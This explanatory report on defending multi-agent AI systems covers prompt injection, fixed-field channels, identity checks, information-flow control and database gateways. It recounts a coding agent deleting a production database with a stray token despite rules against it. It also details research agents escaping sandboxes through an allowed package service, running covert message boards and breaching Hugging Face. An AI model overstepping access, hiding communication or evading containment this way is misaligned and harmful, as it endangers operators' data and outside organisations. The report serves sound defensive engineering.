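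Fixed fields also protect against prompt injection better than you would expect from the arithmetic. An attacker can leak data through them if the recipient knows the code, but an injected instruction works only if the recipient reads the attacker's words and follows them, and a field with listed values can't carry those words. If the engineers define no value for "export the table", the reading agent can't send that request over this channel.

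### A test of fixed fields between agents

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested this approach on a personal assistant that deals with the agents of outside businesses, such as a travel agency. A model converts each ordinary-language message from an outside agent into a list of fields, such as a price per night or a star rating. Ordinary software then removes any field or value that the specification does not permit. A hostile message might fool the model, but the model's output still has to pass the software check.

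Names of hotels and airlines cannot come from a fixed list, so the software replaces them with placeholders. If a hotel's name is an instruction, the assistant receives only "hotel_3", and the software puts the real name back when the assistant replies. The example company could treat the customer's new address the same way. The records agent would handle only a placeholder, and the gateway would insert the address when it updates the database, so no model with database access would read the stranger's text.

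A second filter uses a separate model to make personal data less detailed before the assistant receives it. For example, it might replace a home address with a region. This model never receives the outside agent's messages, so attackers can't use those messages to influence it. A model derived the rules for both filters from earlier conversations.

They ran 864 attacks from ConVerse, a benchmark covering travel, property and insurance. Privacy attacks tried to obtain personal details, and security attacks tried to change the assistant's choices or make it take unauthorised actions. These are the success rates for travel planning:

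| Model | Privacy attacks, no filters | With both filters | Security attacks, no filters | With both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 8% | 55% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 9% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 8% | 19% | 1% |

Privacy was harder to protect. Across all three domains together, 17% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded. The same model played both the assistant and the attacker in each test, so attack success rates without filters may be low partly because the attacker was weak or reluctant.

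With GPT-5, the fixed fields alone cut security attacks from 55% to 1% and privacy attacks from 89% to 21%. Reducing the detail of personal data alone cut them to 31% and 29%, respectively. Neither filter greatly reduced the work completed. Most scores for the finished plans held steady or rose, although Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 87% of the required sub-goals with the filters and 90% without them, a difference that may be due to chance.

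About three quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded persuaded the assistant to choose something the user did not need, such as an insurance add-on. These were valid offers in valid fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues also excluded false data from their threat model, since a made-up price passes the software check if it has the right format. The example company has the same problem, because a stranger can claim to be the customer and the channel will deliver a valid request to change her address. The company would have to confirm the change with her separately.

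The attacks came from a general benchmark, so an attacker who studied the list of fields might do better. Travel bookings and most requests to records agents fit into fields, but a bug report for a coding agent needs free text. If the channel is too restrictive for the work, agents may improvise another one, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Rewording and origin tags

Where agents must exchange free text, a separate model could paraphrase each message to break up a hidden instruction or code. The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues' worm spread less far when agents reworded it, but some of the beliefs that Papadopoulos and colleagues planted kept spreading in altered form. Rewording therefore seems to slow the spread without stopping it. The paraphrasing model also has to read the hostile text, and if it paraphrases an instruction faithfully, the receiving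 agent still gets that instruction.

Origin tags record where text came from without changing it. The reading agent's harness could tag everything the agent writes after opening an outside email, and the gateway could refuse to let tagged text trigger a deletion. The harness has to attach the tag, because a misled agent might leave it off. Tran and colleagues suggest verifiable labels of this kind for incoming messages but have not tested them.

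AWS recommends signing messages that cross trust boundaries, so that no one can alter a message or its tag undetected. The signature proves that the reading agent sent the message, but it isn't evidence that the agent was acting for the company rather than a stranger.

### What agent identity can prove

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA, an identity system in which a central service called the Provider keeps a register of agents and their owners. Each owner writes a contact policy that lists which agents may make contact and how many one-time keys each may have.

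If the company used SAGA, the reading agent would first ask the Provider for permission to contact the records agent. If the policy allows it, the Provider releases one key. The reading agent connects to the records agent, the two verify each other's certificates, and the records agent issues a token that only the reading agent can use. The token expires after a set time or number of requests, after which the reading agent needs another key. With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, a hijacked agent could send at most 150 requests before the owner had to renew its allowance, and the owner could block it sooner.

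Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of attacker. SAGA stopped seven, including agents with expired or stolen tokens, agents absent from the contact policy and an agent that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how many requests it made. The misled reading agent belongs in this last group because its identity is genuine, and it may need only one request to pass on an instruction.

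SAGA is also a poor match for a segmented network, because it assumes that every agent can be reached at a public internet address and its Provider neither carries nor reads the messages. The company could keep the contact policies and tokens but have its broker check them. It would also have to protect the Provider, which the original design assumes will follow the rules. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) examines SAGA with adversaries that may deviate from the protocol in any way.

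### Network, identity or the model?

Researchers disagree about which defences to prioritise. Tran and colleagues favour network controls, because a manipulated agent cannot be trusted to enforce its own rules. Syros and colleagues base their approach on identity. Others train models to resist bad instructions or add warnings to the prompt.

A model's own judgment is a better defense than network engineers sometimes admit, but it does not reliably protect private information. Without any filter, only 4% of security attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, though it was also the attacker. Only the assistant could have rejected the unnecessary insurance add-on, because that required knowing what the user wanted. But 56% of privacy attacks succeeded against the same model. The worm experiments showed that warnings in the prompt give mixed results.

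Identity checks are essential when a permission depends on the caller, especially between organisations, where nobody controls the whole network. They are weaker as the main defence inside one company, because the likely attacker is a legitimate agent that is following malicious instructions from an email and would still pass the check.

The strongest objection to relying on network controls is that an agent can overshare with an approved recipient. A firewall may correctly allow the reading agent to contact a supplier's agent, then let through a message containing a customer's medical history. The context-aware check is meant to catch such disclosures.

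*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of such a check. It splits an OpenClaw assistant that serves several people into four isolated agents that can communicate only through one mediated tool. Fixed rules determine which agent may query which. A model then checks the replies, so that the owner's personal agent can tell a colleague's agent that she is busy on Tuesday but not why. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a similar mediating layer for calls between agents, describes such model-based checks as probabilistic enforcement, so they should not be expected to work every time.

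It is often safer to withhold information from the sending agent than to filter its messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their filters with a simpler one that either passed each item of personal data in full or blocked it. With the simpler filter, 67% of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 5.5% with theirs, because the task needed many of the items in some form and the simpler filter could only pass them in full. A supplier's agent may need to know the delivery region, for example, and a sending agent that knows only the region cannot disclose the street.

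The example company should set network rules first, since most pairs of agents have no reason to communicate and a closed path requires no judgement about content. It should then restrict messages on the remaining paths to fixed fields where possible. It can use context-aware checks only on the few channels that need free text, where errors are most likely and a person may have to decide.

### The delay that checks add

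Identity and format checks are fast. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks between agents on different continents, less than 0.6% of the shortest task's running time. The software check in Abdelnabi and colleagues' converter took under a millisecond.

Checks by a model are slower. Abdelnabi and colleagues use two filters, each of which adds one short model call per turn. If a call took two seconds, a 20-turn conversation would last 80 seconds longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect smaller models to do this work faster. Tran and colleagues would save time by sending only the riskier messages to the slow check, but a message that the classifier wrongly treats as routine would skip that check.

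An address change can wait a minute in a queue, so the company can run thorough checks on that channel. The same checks would delay coding agents more, because they exchange hundreds of short messages, and their engineers would be tempted to let messages through whenever the checking model was slow or unavailable. The channel should fail closed instead, and a broker can hold the messages in its queue until the check is running again.

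## How should an agent reach a production system?

The four records agents in the example company have to change live customer records, so the engineers cannot close the path to the database. They have already put a gateway in front of it. The damage a misled records agent can do now depends on what the agent holds and what the gateway checks.

### No route and no password

A records agent should have neither a network route to the database nor a password for it. With both, it can do anything the password permits, regardless of its instructions. Withholding both also protects the company somewhat if one measure fails. The agent can't use a password it finds in a forgotten file if the firewall blocks the connection, and a connection that somebody opens by mistake is much less useful without a password. The model also can't repeat a password in a message or log if it never received one.

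OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, explains that a valid credential lets an agent use a system but does not establish which actions somebody authorised, so problems can arise even when no credential is stolen. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for. The gateway therefore needs information about the task as well as the caller.

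### One change, from request to result

Suppose an employee asks a records agent to merge a duplicate entry for one customer. When she submits the request, the company's ticket system creates a task token, a signed record of who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task permits. The agent finds the two entries and sends the gateway a proposal:

```
operation   merge_customers
keep        4471
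remove      9025
task        T-318
```

The agent only picks the operation from a list and fills in the parameters, so it cannot ask to "merge everything that looks similar".

The gateway first compares the proposal with the task, which permits one merge for this customer. It then checks the limits, such as 20 changes an hour per agent. Last, it checks the class of data. Records agents may change contact details, but a merge that altered payment details would need a separate permission.

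If the proposal passes, the gateway obtains a credential. OpenAI's guide describes exchanging the task token for a short-lived credential that covers only one resource and one action, and keeping credentials out of the agent's context. The gateway makes this exchange on its own machine, outside the agent's sandbox, and attaches the credential to the request it sends. An attacker who controls the agent therefore finds no database credential in the sandbox.

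This makes the gateway a valuable target. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means the database. If the gateway's database account lacks permission to delete tables or access backups, those limits hold even if the gateway has a bug.

The first credential works only on a recent copy of the database, where the gateway tries the merge. This trial isn't in OpenAI's guide, but it is useful because databases often delete linked records automatically. Removing one duplicate could also remove years of invoices without the agent or the employee knowing. In this case, the trial removes one entry and moves twelve orders, as expected.

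A trial on a copy has limits because somebody may change the live entry in the meantime, and the copy must not send real emails or payments. The gateway should therefore run the live change as a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole, and cancel it if the result differs from the trial.

A single merge is routine, so no person has to approve it. The company might require approval when a change affects more than ten entries or deletes data permanently. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since the reviewer can learn little from a familiar tool's name. The gateway should write this description from the trial's results, because a misled agent might describe its request inaccurately. The approval should cover only the request's exact parameters. Since a person may take an hour to answer, the gateway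 requests the credential for the live database only after approval.

The gateway then makes the change and reports to the agent that it removed one entry and moved twelve orders. It does not return the merged record, which could contain private details the agent doesn't need or an instruction that a stranger once wrote in a notes field. If the gateway refuses a change, its response should name the rule that applied, as it should for a blocked connection.

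OpenAI's guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its permissions as separate operations, because another service may still accept the agent's token after the task has ended. If each database credential expires after a minute, the company has less to revoke in an emergency.

These steps limit the harm but do not prevent it. If the company has 50,000 customers and an attacker misleads all four records agents, a limit of 20 changes an hour per agent still allows 640 wrong changes in an eight-hour day, or 1.3% of the table. The task check would reduce that number, since the attacker would need a matching task for each change. The gateway can also log the old value of every field so that wrong changes can be reversed, though this would be tedious.

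### What each form of access still permits

Fixed operations suit routine changes. Some work needs another form of access.

| Form of access | Useful for | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copy | Reports and analysis | Read everything in the copy, and leak it if any path out is open |
| Fixed operations through a gateway | Routine changes | Make valid but wrong changes, up to the limits |
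| Free queries through a gateway | Questions nobody planned for | Read whatever the gateway's account can read, and change data if that account can write |
| Direct access | Supervised emergency repairs | Do anything the password permits, and probe the database software for weaknesses |

A read-only copy protects the live records but not the customers' privacy. Engineers can remove from it any columns the work does not need, such as names and street addresses for a sales report.

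When an agent can write its own queries, a limit on rows per query doesn't stop it from copying a whole table. If the gateway returns at most 100 rows per query, the agent can copy all 50,000 customer records with 500 queries, which takes just over eight minutes at one query a second. The gateway also needs a limit on the total number of rows.

Checking the text of a query for forbidden words is a poor defence. The code assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested used exact patterns to recognise permitted and forbidden commands. If a command matched the permitted list, the assistant skipped the check for forbidden ones, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. A query language allows similar workarounds. The gateway is safer using a database account that can read only the selected tables, because the database then enforces the limit however the agent words the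 query.

The list of operations also needs maintenance. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write operation to a read-only connector. The gateway should refuse new operations until their owner has reviewed them.

### Separate agents for reading and acting

The gateway cannot distinguish a valid request that began with an employee from one that began with a stranger's email. The company can make the second case less likely by having one agent read outside text and a different agent change records.

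Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can use that combination to steal data. Even without an email tool, an agent can send data to an outside server by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

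He is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, and calls that a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends 20 different emails and the filter independently catches each with 95% probability, at least one gets through 64% of the time.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to damage. It defines three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
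- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Willison's third condition covers only outside communication. Meta's also covers changing state, so Meta's rule also applies to an agent that could damage the customer database without sending anything out.

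The example company's reading agents break the rule because they read email from strangers, the emails contain customers' private details, and the agents can also request web pages. The engineers can fix this by dividing the agents into two groups.

| Agent | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Yes | Yes, the emails | No, it can only send fixed fields to the broker |
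| Web reader | Yes | No | Yes, it requests pages |
| Records agent | No, it receives only checked fields and placeholders | Yes | Yes, through the gateway |
| Coding agent | Yes, outside documentation | Yes, source code | Yes, so a person reviews each change before release |

The mail reader has no passwords and no outbound network access. The records agent can act but never receives the raw email. The coding agents are harder to restrict because their work needs all three properties. OpenAI's guide suggests letting such an agent propose a code change but not merge it.

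An agent can also switch configuration once during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

The rule has a weakness in multi-agent systems because it counts the properties of one agent in one session. The mail reader and the records agent each have only two. But if the mail reader could send free text, the stranger's words would reach the records agent, which would then have all three. So the engineers must count properties along the whole route, as they do when they graph what can reach what.

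### Tracking where data came from

Dividing the work between agents is a coarse solution, because an employee may reasonably ask one assistant to read an email and act on it. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, try to make this safe by recording the origin of each piece of data and checking that origin before every consequential action. Both build on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and another, without tools, reads the untrusted text.

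In CaMeL, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. If an employee requests that customer 4471's address be updated from the customer's latest email, the program fetches the email, uses a quarantined model to extract the address, and calls the update operation with the result. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from the email, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction in the email to export the whole customer table can't change the program, because the privileged model wrote it before the email was fetched, but the email can still supply a false address.

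*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, developed at Microsoft, which attaches two labels to all data. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything derived from an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

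Ordinary software then applies two main rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the agent decided on it in a context free of untrusted data. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it, although a tool that sends data can also be allowed under the first rule. The company can decide which parameters of an operation must be trusted. For a change of address, it could require the customer number to come from the employee but let the address come from the email.

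FIDES keeps untrusted results out of the planning model's context by storing them in variables that the model can pass on without reading. FIDES can also query a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format. Retrieved text cannot change CaMeL's plan, whereas an agent using FIDES can open a variable. The agent's context then becomes untrusted, and the rules restrict its later actions.

### How much security, at what cost

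Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, Slack and travel. FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark when it had suitable policies. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own.

The loss of usefulness depends on the comparison. With the same rules in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. This seems generous, because *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri,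 Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of completed tasks under such designs at up to 30%.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that earlier studies compared secured and unprotected agents unfairly. Those studies required the secured agent to finish without help, but counted the unprotected agent's work as if a person would approve every risky action. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting how many human approvals each agent needs instead. Even basic data tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

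Their own design, PRUDENTIA, adds knowledge of the rules to FIDES so that the agent can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On the WASP benchmark it needed no approvals, but no task there depended on reading untrusted text to choose the next step. The researchers counted the actions that broke a rule and assumed that a person would approve them, so the figures don't measure how carefully people would check.

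PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would help with approval fatigue, but one careless endorsement authorises all ten tasks. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers could hide instructions in text that the code assistant read but the repository's owner could not see on screen. A company that uses endorsement should show the reviewer exactly the text the model will receive.

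Microsoft has begun to offer the approach to customers. Microsoft describes FIDES as middleware in its Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents.

### When protected agents talk to each other

Protecting every agent separately can still leave a gap between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack.

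The database agent and the coordinator ran the same programs as they had without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became trusted when it crossed the boundary.

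The problem is also provably general. If a system has more than one agent and at least one tool can return untrusted data, some request lets that data alter another agent's plan, or the same agent's plan when its parent calls it again. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results into each other's instructions, so the obvious remedy is to stop them from passing results this way.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction in each message from any data that came from a tool. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model. The tool data travels as a variable, which the program can use but the planning model cannot read. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The placeholders that Abdelnabi and colleagues used for hotel names serve much the same purpose.

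Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for multi-agent systems and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each arrangement. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents exploited the gap between them.

The averages hide large differences between models. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because the attacks did not adapt to the defence and, according to the paper, larger tests with adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model tested. Multi-CaMeL's result is more convincing because the software's rule explains it. The tests also ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, so they show that it protects the plan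 but not whether it protects the data.

On AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator delegates professional tasks to four other agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance, although the trend was uneven.

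A loss of 14 points may be acceptable for an assistant with access to customer records, but less acceptable for one that drafts meeting notes. The example company's records agents can avoid much of this loss because their operations are already fixed and few depend on free text. CaMeL and FIDES are more useful for open-ended office work, where nobody can list the operations in advance.

### The PocketOS deletion

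The clearest public case of an agent with too much access to production happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where changes are tested.

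The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. One request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

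Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account and reports that the company has since recovered all the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies elsewhere.

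Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types and says this token had access to the whole account because the process for creating it did not make the choice clear. Either way, a token meant for managing domains could delete a production database.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. But the agent did delete the volume even though Crane's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions warned against destructive actions.

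Neither account includes a test of what would have prevented the deletion, so the following is inference. The gateway's task check would most likely have stopped it, because the check would not have allowed an agent on a staging task to perform any operation on a production volume. An approval step might also have stopped it, since a request to delete a production database and its backups is easy to recognise as unusual. Crane asks for a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email.

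Both steps work only if the agent has no other route. It had found a working token on disk, so it could have bypassed the gateway if its machine could still connect to Railway. A domain allowlist would probably not have helped, because the agent may have needed the same Railway interface for its work in staging. The firewall would have had to let only the gateway connect to Railway. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox would also have worked, but only if somebody had found and removed the forgotten token.

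The Rule of Two would not have prevented the deletion. Crane's account mentions no hostile text, so the agent had only access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, a combination the rule permits. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. CaMeL and FIDES would probably have allowed the deletion too, because they are designed to stop untrusted data from influencing an action, and this bad decision seems to have come from the model itself.

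Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. The delay is a valuable last defence because it works even when every earlier check fails, but it can't recall leaked data. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and predefined tools. An agent can still use a predefined tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

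Backups need separate credentials as well as separate storage. Matsuoka points out that an attack is especially damaging when the agents or credentials that can destroy the data can also alter its backups. In the example company, neither the records agents nor the gateway should be able to delete a backup. The engineers should also regularly search the agents' machines for old tokens.

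## What did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show about allowed services?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. They got out through a software package service that their operator, OpenAI, had deliberately let them use. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, already had a route to the system it damaged.

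The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do.

Most of the evidence comes from two documents published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the network, the company's response and its later changes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved, mainly between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded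 the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so most of what is known about OpenAI's network comes from OpenAI.

### A package service that also carried notes

Each run had its own container. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them connect to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Like the example company's package store, Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the sandboxes. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

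On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing database file and deliberately stored a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

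The agents did this without exploiting any flaw. The shared credential allowed them to store files that other agents could read, even though OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its list of events.

The agents gained a route to the internet on May 26, when they used a flaw in Artifactory, and partly information from the message board, to make it request outside addresses for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused a second permitted service, a web cache that let some workloads read internet pages but also forwarded write requests. They sent write requests through it using Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this misuse of the cache contributed to the July intrusion.

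### The warnings and the restart

An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security incident in July still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On June 26, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents kept their access until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on July 4.

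OpenAI then took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the board. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route with the known flaw and restricted the types of requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. The agents had found another flaw in the rebuilt service, which had been online for less than two days. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. This time they wrote messages in folder names, using requests that required no login, so removing the shared credential did not stop them.

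Restarting with clean files would have been less effective here than it usually is for an agent infected by a worm, because the research model had trained while the first board and the internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents. The rebuild erased the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned from using them.

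### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used this board, but most of those cooperated. Of the 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

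The firewall rules would not have revealed this, because they permitted no connections between agents. Like the shared wiki described earlier, the board still connected every pair of its users, about 719,400 pairs.

The agents' tasks also gave them a reason to keep looking for a way out. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had worked out how to generate the required answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

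OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on July 19, and responders began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours later. The next day, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a service the controls allowed.

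The rest of the route depended on other organisations' systems.

| Dates | Path | Why it was open |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–9 | Sandbox to package service to internet | The sandboxes needed packages, and a flaw let agents choose what the service fetched |
| July 9 | Internet to an application at Modal, a cloud provider | A Modal customer had left the application open without a login |
| July 10–11 | Internet to Hugging Face's data-processing servers | The servers process files that users upload, and agents had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset |
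| July 11–12 | Data-processing servers to Hugging Face's clusters | The servers gave access to credentials with broad permissions |
| July 12–13 | The application at Modal to Hugging Face's private code | The clusters stored a key to the company's private network |

Modal's own isolation held, and the agents controlled only the customer's container. They used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

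The agents sent commands to the Hugging Face servers they had taken over through a public dataset on Hugging Face, so they did not need a direct connection. The servers collected the commands and put the results in the same dataset. A rule that blocked the servers from the wider internet would not have been enough, because the servers were communicating through their own company's platform.

### Which of Hugging Face's boundaries held

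Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attacker had moved from a data-processing server into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. On July 27 it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

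Several internal boundaries held. According to Intelliway's summary of that timeline, *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the credential store refused 84 operations, and no attempt to change anything in the company's cloud accounts succeeded. An allowlist also blocked a connection to a managed database. OpenAI reports that the agents had already stolen production database credentials, so the allowlist probably protected the database when the password no longer could.

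The first attack on the data-processing servers also failed. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's commentary, describes how an agent tried to make a server fetch the cloud metadata address. The software that loads datasets rejected every address outside Hugging Face's own platform. But this check was in the application, so it no longer applied once agents could run their own commands on a server. They then queried the metadata address directly and got temporary credentials. A network rule on the server could have blocked both attempts.

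Hugging Face had divided its systems into separate clusters, but a connector credential shared between them largely cancelled the benefit. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that a storage component had permission to start programs anywhere in its cluster. From there, the agents read a stored secret that contained 136 keys. One gave access to the company's virtual private network (VPN), and another belonged to the shared connector, which had full administrator rights. The agents gained control of two clusters within a second.

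Agents also got past the network protection around Hugging Face's code repositories. They used the VPN key to connect the application at Modal to Hugging Face's private network, then downloaded four private repositories. An allowlist of permitted machines would have been harder to get past than a key that worked from anywhere.

The two companies' accounts of the build system are hard to reconcile. Intelliway reports that a policy blocked a malicious build script. OpenAI says its agents changed a private repository and got the build system to run code that contacted an outside address, though nobody merged or released the change. These may have been separate attempts, in which case the policy stopped only one of them.

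Anzenna argues that the controls that worked made things unreachable, while those that failed depended on somebody noticing. This fits the database but not the credential store, which was reachable but refused the requests. The shared connector key also failed because it simply had too many permissions.

The damage to customers was small considering how far the agents got. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared related to cybersecurity tests. The agents' goals may have limited the damage as much as the controls did, since an attacker who wanted customer data would have used the same access differently.

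### What an allowlist entry permits

OpenAI had allowed its agents to reach the package service, and the package service to reach the internet, so the agents had a path to the internet through it. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over".

An agent may not even have to take over an allowed service to misuse it. On May 26, the agents only needed Artifactory to fetch an address they chose. The notes required even less, since Artifactory only had to store a file and show it to others. Taking over Artifactory gave the agents more access, including the ability to run commands on it and, on July 19, a route into the cluster that hosted it.

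The example company's engineers therefore need to find out where the package store and the code repository can each connect, who else can read what an agent leaves there, and which systems each one's administrator account can control. The code repository may be riskier because its purpose is to store text that other agents read, and many repositories can also start builds or notify outside services when something changes.

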